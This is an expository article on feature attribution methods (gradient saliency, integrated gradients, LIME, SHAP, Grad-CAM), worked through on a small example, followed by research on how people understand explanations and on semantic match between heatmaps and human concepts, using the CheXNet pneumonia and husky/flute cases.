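# Feature attribution explanations and whether people understand them: semantic match in SHAP, LIME, saliency maps and integrated gradients

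## How feature attribution methods produce their numbers

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining the output of a machine-learning model. A feature is one entry of the model's input, such as a pixel in a photograph, a word in a review or a blood pressure reading in a patient's record. For one input and one output, a feature attribution method gives each feature a number that represents its contribution to the output. For example, a hospital model might estimate a patient's risk of dying in intensive care at 30%, when the average patient's risk is 17%. The attribution might add 12 percentage points for age and 5 for a high lactate level, and subtract 4 for normal blood pressure. Doctors use these numbers to judge whether a prediction is based on sensible information, and developers use them to look for bugs. Both can draw false conclusions from correctly computed numbers.

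People want explanations because many of the most accurate models are black boxes. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) say deep networks are opaque because of their vast numbers of parameters, their complex designs and the many successive non-linear steps between input and output. Someone with full access to such a network can print every parameter and still have no idea why it labelled a photograph "otter". A model is also called a black box when a user can send it inputs and read its outputs but cannot look inside.

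Feature attribution is post-hoc, meaning that it explains a trained model without changing it. It is also local, in that it explains the prediction for one input at a time. For example, age may dominate the prediction for one patient and hardly matter for the next.

Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, write feature attribution as e = M(f, x, y), where f is the model, x the input, y its label and M the attribution method. The result e is the attribution vector, a list or grid with one number per feature. For a classifier, f is usually the score of a single class, so the same photograph has one attribution for "cat" and another for "dog". A bar chart can show e for ten measurements from a patient's record. A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features, too many to read as numbers, so the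 software shows the attributions as colours over the image. This display is called a heatmap or, for images, a saliency map.

### An example to work by hand

Suppose the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² · x₂ and the input is (1, 2). The output is 1² · 2 = 2. How much of that 2 comes from x₁, and how much from x₂?

The question can be answered only relative to a specified alternative. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) compares this to ordinary blame, where people hold a cause responsible by imagining what would have happened without it. In feature attribution, the alternative is the baseline, a reference input or set of inputs against which the method measures contributions. The paper suggests an all-black image for image networks and an all-zero vector for text networks, while SHAP users often take a sample of the training data. In this example the baseline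 is (0, 0), where the output is 0.

### The gradient saliency map

The oldest of the methods here needs no baseline. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a model that needs no explaining, one whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values. In such a model the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but close to any particular image a weighted sum approximates it (this is the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights in that approximation are the partial derivatives of the score at that image:

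eᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x

A single backward pass through the network, the same operation used in training, yields all the derivatives. A colour pixel has three, for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest in absolute value, so their maps show how strongly each pixel affects the output but not whether the effect is positive or negative. The maps also carry information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 localisation contest and reached a top-5 error of 46.4%. The winner's error was 29.9%, but they had trained their network only on image labels, without any boxes.

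In the example, ∂f/∂x₁ = 2x₁x₂ = 4 and ∂f/∂x₂ = x₁² = 1, so the attribution is (4, 1). Raising x₁ from 1 to 1.01 increases the output by about 0.04, and raising x₂ by 0.01 increases it by 0.01. These values are rates of change that hold only for small steps, and their sum, 5, has no particular relation to the output of 2.

Attributions based on small changes to the input can be badly misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, a small change in x has no effect on the output, so x gets an attribution of zero even though it is the function's only feature.

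Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), a popular related method for image models, uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer instead of at the input. This layer holds a stack of small grids (feature maps) that respond to different visual patterns. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get that grid's weight, adds the weighted grids together, and sets negative totals to zero. In the networks the paper describes, the result is a coarse 14 by 14 heatmap, which software then stretches over the picture. Grad-CAM cannot be applied to the two-variable example, which has no convolutional layer.

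### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' own remedy for flat spots is to collect slopes all the way from the baseline to the input. Their method, integrated gradients, draws a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages the gradient along the line, and multiplies each feature's average by the distance that feature travelled:

eᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

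The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so the line in the example consists of the points (α, 2α). The slope in x₁ along this line is 2 · α · 2α = 4α², which averages 4/3. Since x₁ changes by 1, its attribution is 4/3 · 1 = 4/3. The slope in x₂ is α², which averages 1/3. Since x₂ changes by 2, its attribution is 1/3 · 2 = 2/3. The two attributions sum to exactly 2.

The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′) because each small step along the line from x′ to x changes the output slightly, each feature contributes part of that change through its own slope, and the changes over the whole line total f(x) − f(x′). This property is called completeness. In general, it means that the attributions add up to the model's output minus its output on the baseline, or minus its average output when the baseline is a set of inputs.

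Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they advise developers to check the total every time. With 50 points, their formula gives (1.374, 0.687) for the example, about 3% too high.

When a feature equals its baseline value, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero, so the feature's attribution is zero however much the model depends on it. With an all-black baseline, the black patches of a panda always get zero attribution. More generally, the attributions depend on the baseline. If the baseline in the example moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), only x₂ changes along the line and the attribution becomes (0, 2), although the model, the input, the output and the total attribution of 2 stay the same. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*,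 make the same point with f = x₁x₂ and regard both answers as valid because they compare the input with different baselines.

The original 2017 paper on integrated gradients stated that completeness holds for any function that is differentiable almost everywhere, but this condition is not sufficient. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) state in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that completeness holds if the function has continuous derivatives everywhere, or if it has bounded slopes and is differentiable at almost every point of every straight line between two inputs. Other researchers found counterexamples to the claims that integrated gradients is the only method with certain desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) have since given four lists of properties, in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, that each uniquely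 identify it within a given class of methods.

### LIME

Gradients require access to the model's internals, and they are useless for models such as collections of decision trees, whose output is flat except where it jumps. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method works on any classifier by querying it. LIME imitates the model near one input with a simple formula and presents that formula as the explanation.

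The procedure starts by rewriting the input as a row of on/off switches, one per word for a text or one per patch for an image. LIME then makes perturbed copies of the input by turning random switches off, which deletes those words or greys out those patches, and records the model's output on each copy. Copies that resemble the original count for more. The weight of a copy z is

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

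where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls away. Finally LIME fits a linear model g to the recorded outputs. It picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² over all copies, and it allows no more than K features to have a coefficient other than zero, so that a person can take the result in. The coefficients are the attribution.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and classifies 94% of held-out posts correctly. For one post, the words with the largest coefficients included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class.

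With two features there are only four on/off combinations, so a simplified LIME can try them all and weight them equally. "Off" means the baseline value 0. The outputs are f(0, 0) = 0, f(1, 0) = 0, f(0, 2) = 0 and f(1, 2) = 2. The slope for x₁ is the average output with x₁ on, which is 1, minus the average with x₁ off, which is 0. The slope for x₂ is also 1, by the same arithmetic. The four outputs average 0.5, and the intercept must be −0.5 for the linear model to have the same average. The fitted model is therefore g = −0.5 + z₁ + z₂, where each z is 1 for on and 0 for off.

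At the actual input, this formula gives 1.5, while the model gives 2. No coefficients would make it match the model on all four points, because the model multiplies its inputs and g can only add them. The user also chooses how to weight the copies by their proximity to the input, and this choice changes the coefficients even though the model stays the same. If each switched-off feature halves a copy's weight, the best slopes are 4/3 each, the intercept is −8/9 and the prediction at the input rises to about 1.78.

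Real inputs have far too many combinations to try them all, and sampling them at random adds noise. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this noise. But *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for auditing explanations in production systems, cites a demonstration by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola that LIME can give qualitatively different explanations for the same prediction from one run to the next.

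### SHAP

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) noticed that LIME and five other methods express an output in the same form, as a constant plus one term for each feature that is present. They asked which terms would satisfy three conditions. Local accuracy requires the formula to reproduce the model's output at the actual input, which LIME can fail to do. Missingness requires a feature absent from the input to have an attribution of zero. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present, its attribution does not go down.

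Only one solution meets all three. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley had published it in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a team among its players, and Lundberg and Lee's version for models is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present, d the number of features and s the number in S. The attribution of feature i is

eᵢ = Σ s! (d − s − 1)! / d! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

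with the sum running over every set S that leaves out i. The bracket holds the change in output when feature i joins the features in S. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly those features come before i if the features arrive in random order. A SHAP value is therefore the average change a feature makes on arrival, over all possible orders.

The two features in the example can be added in two orders. If x₁ is added first, the output stays at 0 because f(1, 0) = f(0, 0) = 0. Adding x₂ then raises it to 2, so x₂ gets all the credit. If x₂ is added first, it changes nothing, and x₁ gets the full credit of 2. Averaging over both orders gives (1, 1). The total is 2 because every order begins at the baseline output and ends at the actual one, so SHAP is also complete.

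Integrated gradients gave (4/3, 2/3) for the same input and baseline. The results differ because SHAP uses only the model's outputs at the four on/off combinations, where x₁² and x₁ are equal, so the exponent doesn't affect its result. Integrated gradients uses the points between the baseline and the input, where the exponent does matter. Sundararajan and colleagues give a starker example, a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, evaluated at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first feature, while Shapley values split it equally between the two. They concede that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective.

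The simplified LIME also gave slopes of (1, 1). Equal weights always reproduce the Shapley values with two features, but not always with three. For x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), SHAP gives each feature 1/3, while an equally weighted fit gives each 1/4. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make a LIME-style regression return Shapley values for any number of features, and called the method Kernel SHAP. Its weights are infinite for the combinations with all features on and all features off, which forces the fitted formula to match the model exactly at those two combinations.

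The number of feature sets doubles with every added feature and passes a million at 20 features, so Kernel SHAP uses only a sample of them. For models made of decision trees, a variant called TreeSHAP uses the tree structure to compute exact values quickly.

The other difficulty is defining what it means for a feature to be "present", since most models cannot run with half their inputs missing. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's average output over cases that share the known values, which are those of the features in S. If a patient is 190 cm tall and weight is treated as absent, this means averaging over the weights of people that tall. Most software, as Bilodeau and colleagues note, averages over everyone's weight instead because it is easier, so it runs the model on some improbable combinations of height and weight. The two averages agree when the features are independent but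 can differ a good deal otherwise.

### Completeness and linearity

The theory pairs completeness with a second property, linearity. In Bilodeau and colleagues' definition, if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's attribution must equal what the method would give for that feature's function alone. Sundararajan and colleagues use a broader version, in which the attribution for a weighted sum of two models is the same weighted sum of their attributions. In the example, adding 3x₂ to the model raises its output at the input by 6. Because the new term involves only x₂, the SHAP values go from (1, 1) to (1, 7).

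| Method | Attribution for x₁² · x₂ at (1, 2) | Complete | Linear | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (4, 1) | No | Yes, with signs kept | How fast does the output change if this feature changes slightly? |
| Integrated gradients | (4/3, 2/3) | Yes, for well-behaved functions | Yes | How much of the change from the baseline comes through this feature if all features move together in a straight line? |
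| LIME, simplified | (1, 1), intercept −0.5 | Only in special cases | Yes, without the limit of K features | What weight does this feature get in the additive formula that best imitates the model nearby? |
| SHAP | (1, 1) | Yes | Yes | How much does switching this feature from baseline to actual value add, averaged over all orders? |

Taking absolute values, as Simonyan and colleagues do for their maps, makes the gradient method nonlinear, because slopes of opposite sign no longer cancel. Sarpong and Commey list LIME as linear, which is true of a plain regression on a fixed set of copies. It is no longer true when LIME is limited to K features, because an addition to the model can change which K features are kept. Grad-CAM is not in the table because it scores regions of an internal layer and does not divide the output among the input's features.

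Completeness constrains only the total of the attributions, although it is sometimes taken as a sign of quality. The attributions (4/3, 2/3), (1, 1) and (0, 2) are all complete, and (50, −48) would be too, because each pair sums to 2. How the total is divided depends on the baseline, the path and the other conditions, and researchers have not agreed on these. Taimeskhanov and Garreau write that consensus on what makes an explanation correct is still elusive. Methods also disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

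### Where the methods are in use

Despite this, practitioners still use these methods in everyday work. *TRACE*, from October 2026, still treats TreeSHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients as the standard options for models in production. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 language technology specialists about the explanation methods they had used in their projects. Eight named SHAP, seven named LIME and six named a gradient-based method such as integrated gradients. Fifteen interviews are too few to establish market shares, but the ranking fits what other fields report.

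Medicine is the best-documented of those fields. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) counts 17 papers that used SHAP and 7 that used Grad-CAM, the two most common methods in its collection. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025), which covers clinical decision support systems, lists uses of SHAP in predicting intensive-care deaths, hospital readmissions and surgical complications. Age, laboratory values and vital signs are frequently the highest-ranked features.

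Researchers choose a method largely by the type of data they have. *Enhancing SHAP Explainability for Diagnostic and Prognostic ML Models in Alzheimer Disease* (2026) reports that researchers studying the disease mainly use SHAP and LIME for tables of test scores and clinical measurements, and Grad-CAM for brain scans. It criticizes earlier SHAP studies of the disease for relying mostly on visual inspection of a single model's explanations.

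## What it means to understand an attribution

A doctor who reads a SHAP chart by eye has to get several things right. In the earlier example, the intensive-care patient's 30% risk was the 17% average plus 12 points for age and 5 for lactate, minus 4 for blood pressure.

Each bar shows how much one of a patient's values contributed to a single prediction. A doctor who sees the long age bar and concludes that the model relies mainly on age is generalizing from one patient to all of them. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small et al., 2023) mentions earlier research in which users generalized in this way.

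The doctor also needs to know that the bars measure percentage points of predicted risk above or below the average. Someone who reads the age bar as "12% of this patient's risk comes from age" would attribute 3.6 points to age instead of 12. A hurried reader may also overlook the size of the blood pressure bar because it comes last and points left, but it moved the estimate almost as far as lactate did. Without it the total would be 34%.

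Inferring what the model would do is much harder, and the doctor could get it wrong even after reading every bar correctly. Suppose the doctor subtracts lactate's SHAP value from the predicted risk and concludes that with a normal lactate level the model would put the risk at 25%. That may be wrong, because a SHAP value is an average over many orders of adding features. For x₁² · x₂ at (1, 2), SHAP gave each feature 1, yet setting either feature to zero lowers the output by 2.

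### Understanding as an ability

In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose defining understanding by what a person can do. They sort the relevant abilities into six groups and illustrate them with a system that ranks job applicants.

- **Recognizing:** the hiring manager sees that the 10 beside April's name is her rank.
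- **Assessing:** April can judge whether her rejection was reasonable or relied on something it shouldn't have.
- **Predicting:** a careers consultant can tell in advance that the system will rank April highly.
- **Intervening:** April can change her application so that she ranks higher, or a developer can change the system.
- **Explaining:** the manager can say what caused the ranking.
- **Designing:** a developer can specify a whole system, part by part, that meets the requirements.

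The later abilities tend to be more demanding, though Speith and colleagues put intervening and explaining on the same level and allow for exceptions. The doctor who misread the age bar as 12% of the risk failed at recognizing, and the one who expected 25% failed at predicting.

On this account, asking whether people understand an explanation makes little sense unless we say which ability they need. April wants to assess one decision. An auditor has to predict whether the system will go on treating groups fairly, and a developer who finds that it no longer does has to intervene.

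One objection is that a person might understand a system but lack the words to explain it. Another is that a person can seem to have the abilities without understanding, by parroting an explanation or guessing an output by luck. Speith and colleagues reply that parroting isn't really explaining and lucky guessing isn't really predicting. This reply comes close to including understanding in the definition of the abilities. Their practical advice is more convincing. Experimenters should ask people to put the explanation in their own words and to make predictions for a range of altered cases, which someone who was parroting or guessing would fail. They also grant that, on a more demanding philosophical view, abilities are only fallible evidence of understanding.

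Researchers have not agreed on a definition of understanding. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto of open problems, reports no consensus on whether only true explanations can provide understanding. It also separates understanding why a model made one prediction from understanding the model as a whole, and suggests that the two may draw on different mental abilities. Some later work has adopted the ability-based definition, including *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), which uses it to write requirements for systems that explain themselves.

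### Understanding as a match

Another approach starts with the reader's mental model of the AI. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, distinguish what an explanation communicates from what its reader comprehends, and look for places where the two differ. They count an explanation as successful if the reader's mental model is coherent, meaning that the AI's further behaviour does not contradict it. Nobody can check all future behaviour, so success is always relative to how long someone has searched for contradictions. A reader who finds one can revise the mental model and try again.

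Jacovi and colleagues draw on psychological research into how people explain one another's behaviour to describe what readers put into such a mental model. People habitually use a few "folk concepts", and they apply them to machines too. The paper's example is a self-driving car that drives at 50 km/h in a 20 zone because dirt on its camera made the software misread a 20 sign as a 50 sign. The car hits a bump, can no longer steer and crashes into a wall.

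The sign, the camera and the dirt are *representation causes*, things in the world that affected how the software represented its surroundings. The *internal representation* is the software's record of a 50 km/h limit. The bump is an *external cause* because it changed the outcome without changing anything the software had registered. People understand all of these by comparison with a *contrast case*, such as the same drive with a clean camera.

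Feature attribution supplies representation causes, the parts of the input that influenced the output. It leaves out the internal representation, which is how the model encoded those parts. For text, it usually also leaves the contrast case implicit. Suppose a classifier labels the review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and the heatmap highlights "Mexican". One reader compares it with "Best Indian" and concludes that the model responds to nationality. Another compares it with "Best fish" and concludes that it responds to the type of food. The heatmap fits both readings, and at least one of these readers may wrongly predict the model's output on another review.

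Jacovi and colleagues make a conceptual argument about what fictional readers might conclude, and do not measure how often real readers reach those conclusions. They acknowledge that many neural networks have no internal symbols for "nationality" or "type of food", so there may be no correct way to fill in the missing information. The diagnosis is still useful because it traces the error to the reader's guess about that information, which checking the attribution's arithmetic will not reveal. Cinà and colleagues later represented this kind of mismatch with a diagram whose two routes must agree.

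The two accounts mostly agree on testing the reader on new cases. They disagree about a reader who has a false theory of the model but never encounters a counterexample. Jacovi and colleagues would call the explanation successful so far, because they treat a correct description of the model as helpful but not necessary. By Speith and colleagues' standard, this reader can predict what the model does but cannot explain it.

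### Faithfulness, plausibility, trust and satisfaction

Researchers often measure a property close to understanding and report it as understanding. Four such properties are very common, and an explanation can have any of them without its reader understanding the model.

**Faithfulness** is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, call it correctness and stress that it is a property of the explanation, separate from whether the user understands it. Researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, so they estimate faithfulness with tests such as deleting the highest-ranked features to see whether the output changes. Different tests can give conflicting results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still calls faithfulness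 an open validation problem.

Xuan and colleagues show that people can misunderstand an explanation even when it is faithful to the model. They gave 200 people in the UK, most of them without a technical background, explanations of models that predict disease risk. The models were simple enough for the explanations to be exactly right. One explanation was a bar chart of how important each health measurement was to the model overall. When participants judged a statement about the chart's content, such as whether glucose was the most important factor, 68% were correct. They also judged a statement that the chart could not settle, for example that raising someone's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The chart did not show whether each measurement raised or lowered the risk, so the right answer was "cannot infer". Fewer than 39% gave that answer, and those who got it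 wrong were more confident than those who got it right.

**Plausibility** is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) show the difference with an imagined heatmap that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they accept more of the correct outputs and reject more of the wrong ones. Their decisions improve even though they learn nothing about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who consults a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend.

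**Trust** is a person's willingness to rely on the model. Baer and colleagues list several studies in which explanations raised trust even when they were incorrect. People who trust a model more because of an incorrect explanation have learned nothing true about the model.

**Satisfaction** is the reader's feeling that an explanation is clear and sufficient. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, eight participants called the feature-based explanations helpful and clear. Their comments don't show whether they could predict the model's decision on the next application. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, participants' ratings of the explanations were related to how well they predicted the AI only when the explanations were fully correct. Part of the problem is what psychologists call the "illusion of explanatory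 depth", which *Information That Matters* (2024) describes as overestimating one's own understanding. Speith and colleagues rule out self-reports as a measure of understanding because such reports cannot separate a sense of understanding from the abilities that should go with it.

### What ratings of faithfulness can show

*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, December 2025) introduced FeatureSHAP, a version of SHAP for models that write or summarise code. FeatureSHAP groups the input into meaningful pieces, such as one requirement in a prompt or one statement in a program. It gives each piece a share of a total of 1 and displays that share as a percentage and a shade of colour.

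Vitale and colleagues showed six examples to 37 people from their own academic network, nearly half of them PhD students. They measured faithfulness by asking participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the most intensely highlighted parts mattered most to the model's output. The median rating was 4 for both tasks, although it was 3 for one code-generation example. They concluded that participants found the explanations faithful and useful.

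The participants saw an input, an output and the highlighting, but they could not find out what the model would have written if a highlighted requirement had been missing. They could only compare the highlighting with their own idea of what should matter. The paper similarly describes the question as a check on whether the attributions aligned with participants' own judgement of importance, which is a measure of plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against this procedure five years earlier, arguing that people cannot judge faithfulness because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

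Even a faithful explanation could get a low rating. One participant complained that the highlighting sometimes missed key requirements. A low rating doesn't show whether FeatureSHAP scored those requirements wrongly or the model disregarded them. If the model disregarded them, the highlighting was right and had exposed a likely bug.

People naturally make this kind of check. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for non-experts, participants who saw a ranking of features immediately compared it with their own judgement. This is a sensible way to look for a bad model, as long as the explanation is faithful.

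A separate test in the paper, without human raters, provides better evidence on faithfulness. Vitale and colleagues inserted an irrelevant sentence into each prompt, such as one about zebras navigating caves by sonar, and kept only the cases where the output stayed exactly the same. A faithful method should give the inserted sentence almost no attribution. Across models and tasks, FeatureSHAP gave it 0.01 to 0.05 on average, while random scoring gave it 0.16 to 0.19.

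Even this test is easier to pass than it looks. In a harder version, the inserted text came from another task in the same collection. The researchers also had a language model, GPT-5-mini, estimate the scores from the prompt and the output without running the model under study, so its estimates could reflect only what looked relevant. FeatureSHAP did significantly better in six of eight comparisons, but the average scores were close, at 0.009 to 0.035 for FeatureSHAP and 0.014 to 0.031 for GPT-5-mini. The ratings from the 37 participants still suggest that developers would accept explanations of this kind and feel helped by them, but the survey didn't test whether the developers understood the model any better.

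### Forward simulation

Instead of asking people whether they understand an explanation, researchers can test them with a task. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and its explanation and predicts the model's output. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) bases its definition of interpretability on this idea, saying that people understand the rules a model uses if they can apply them to predict its output correctly. In a typical experiment, people first study examples with the outputs shown, then predict the outputs for new examples.

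Baer and colleagues' experiment shows how to test this fairly. Participants saw wavy curves, each with a heatmap over one stretch, and predicted whether a simulated AI would assign the curve to class A or class B. The AI's rule was to choose A if the relevant stretch had a peak and B if it had a valley. The curves represented nothing in the real world, so background knowledge didn't help. The heatmap showed where to look but not the class, so participants had to examine the curve there and work out the rule.

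Without such precautions, people can predict well for the wrong reasons. If the doctor's chart shows the average and all the bars, anyone can predict the output by calculating 17 + 12 + 5 − 4. When the model is accurate, people can also rely on their knowledge of the subject. Someone who correctly sorted Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup posts by reading them would match their classifier 94% of the time, without suspecting that it relied on the word "Posting".

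A low score is also ambiguous. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a wrong prediction proves the reader's mental model conflicts with the AI somewhere, but does not show where. The explanation may also be at fault, since even a careful reader will predict badly from an unfaithful heatmap. Baer and colleagues could control for this because they had built the classifier's rule themselves. With a real black box, an experimenter usually can't tell whether the explanation was misleading or the reader misunderstood it.

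Prediction is only one of the six abilities. Some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used. Someone who can predict may also be unable to intervene, because intervening requires reasoning backwards from a desired output to the change that would produce it. A doctor who correctly predicts 30% for the patient in intensive care may not know which measurements would have to change for the model to output 20%.

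## Semantic match between an explanation and a human concept

People put a heatmap into words, such as "the model found the dog's head", and then use those words to judge the model or predict what it will do, rather than reasoning directly with the thousands of numbers behind the heatmap. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic match*, argue that readers of heatmaps make mistakes in this translation. When the translation is right, what the explanation captures agrees with the concept the reader has in mind, which they call semantic match. Their argument is conceptual, with no new experiments, and starts from two heatmaps that other researchers had published.

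### The pneumonia heatmap

One example comes from CheXNet, a network that estimates the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained it on 112,120 X-rays, and it slightly outscored the average of four radiologists on a test set of 420 X-rays. They also drew heatmaps to show which areas of an X-ray most indicated disease.

Their method was a forerunner of Grad-CAM. If fₖ is one of the small grids in the network's last convolutional layer and wₖ is the weight it has in the score for a disease, the heatmap is

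M = Σ wₖ · fₖ

A high value in one cell of M means that the patterns in that part of the X-ray, whatever they are, raised the score.

The practising radiologist who wrote the captions for the published heatmaps went well beyond this. In one caption, the radiologist credits the model with detecting airspace disease in two lobes of the lungs and so arriving at pneumonia. In another, for a patient with a collapsed lung and a chest tube, the radiologist credits the model with detecting the abnormal lung. But doctors insert chest tubes to treat collapsed lungs. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, note that the tubes often appear in this collection's X-rays of the condition, and that a network may learn to detect the tube instead. Because the tube and the lung are on the same side of the chest and the grid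 has only 7 by 7 cells, a network that had learned to find tubes could produce much the same heatmap. It would miss patients who hadn't been treated yet.

Zech and colleagues also rebuilt CheXNet and trained it on X-rays from two hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from one and 1.2% from the other, so the hospital alone was a good predictor of the diagnosis. A separate network identified the hospital for over 99.9% of these X-rays. On average, about 36 of the 49 cells in an image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so the network did not need the metal markers that technicians place in the corner. The pneumonia network trained on both systems reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those systems but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third. (AUC is the probability that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random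 patient without it.) Heat over a lung might therefore come from a hospital's image processing.

The original CheXNet was trained on images from one hospital, so it could not have used this shortcut, but others may have been available. Zech and colleagues found that a network could distinguish one hospital's emergency X-rays from its inpatient X-rays without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients.

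### The husky and the flute

The other heatmap comes from Rudin (2018), *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. It explains why a network might label a photograph of a dog "Siberian husky" by highlighting the snout and a paw, which seems sensible. Rudin puts it beside the same photograph's heatmap for "transverse flute", which looks essentially the same.

Anyone who saw only the husky heatmap would conclude that the network had recognised a dog's face. The same reasoning makes no sense for the flute heatmap. Rudin says near-identical heatmaps are common because saliency maps tend to highlight edges, which are the same in a photograph whatever the label. She objects to the habit of publishing heatmaps only for the correct label, since they could look just as convincing for a model that was always wrong.

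The evidence on how far this one photograph generalises is mixed. *CASE* (2025) reports that many methods based on a network's internal activations give nearly identical maps for different labels. *There and Back Again* (2020) compared maps for the labels a network ranked most and least likely, over 1,000 photographs, and found that the result depends on the method. With Grad-CAM the two maps were anti-correlated, so areas that were strong in one tended to be weak in the other. But this is an easy comparison. For a photograph of a corgi and a fence, for example, the least likely label was "black widow spider". Maps for two plausible labels could still be similar, and a reader who gets a single heatmap cannot tell whether they are.

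### The diagram

Cinà and colleagues draw semantic match as a diagram that connects a machine's encoding, such as a heatmap, to a human concept, such as "dog's head". An arrow from the heatmap to the concept stands for the reader's translation. The heatmap and the concept each have a meaning, which is a set of states of the world. The heatmap's meaning is the set of inputs that produce it, and the concept's meaning is the set of situations in which a person would use it.

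The diagram has two routes. One goes straight from the heatmap to the inputs that produce it. The other goes from the heatmap to the concept, then to the situations where the concept applies. If both routes end at the same set, mathematicians say the diagram commutes, and Cinà and colleagues say there is a semantic match.

For this to work, an explanation needs a clearly defined meaning and an unambiguous translation into human terms that mean the same or nearly the same thing. It can have one without the other. Suppose a developer establishes that a certain heatmap appears exactly when a photograph contains grey fur beside a dark edge. The heatmap now has a clear meaning, but one user may still translate it as "fur" and another as "wolf".

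In the paper's example of a mismatch, a heatmap on a photograph of a dog seems to show that the machine recognised the dog's head, but a different, spurious input produces the same heatmap. Translating the heatmap as "a dog's head" is therefore invalid, because people wouldn't describe every input that produces it that way. The husky and flute example fits the same scheme if a state of the world is a photograph together with a predicted label. The photograph produces the same heatmap with the label "husky" as with the label "flute", but "a dog's head, so a dog" fits only the "husky" pair.

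Cinà and colleagues call the diagram a crude simplification of complex cognitive and linguistic phenomena. It is useful in practice because it replaces the vague worry that heatmaps mislead people with a comparison between two sets that someone could collect.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case against reading heatmaps by eye can be laid out in four premises:

1. An attribution vector has no built-in conceptual meaning.
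2. The reader supplies one by visual intuition.
3. The reading is right only if the inputs that give such explanations are the ones where the concept applies, and the reverse.
4. A heatmap does not guarantee this.

It follows that nobody should rely on the reading without testing it.

The claim about built-in meaning holds for images, where one pixel's colour means nothing by itself. Attributions have an exact mathematical meaning, given by the formula for M, but that meaning doesn't involve concepts such as heads or pneumonia. The claim fails when the features are named measurements. If systolic blood pressure has the largest attribution, a trained user knows what that feature measures.

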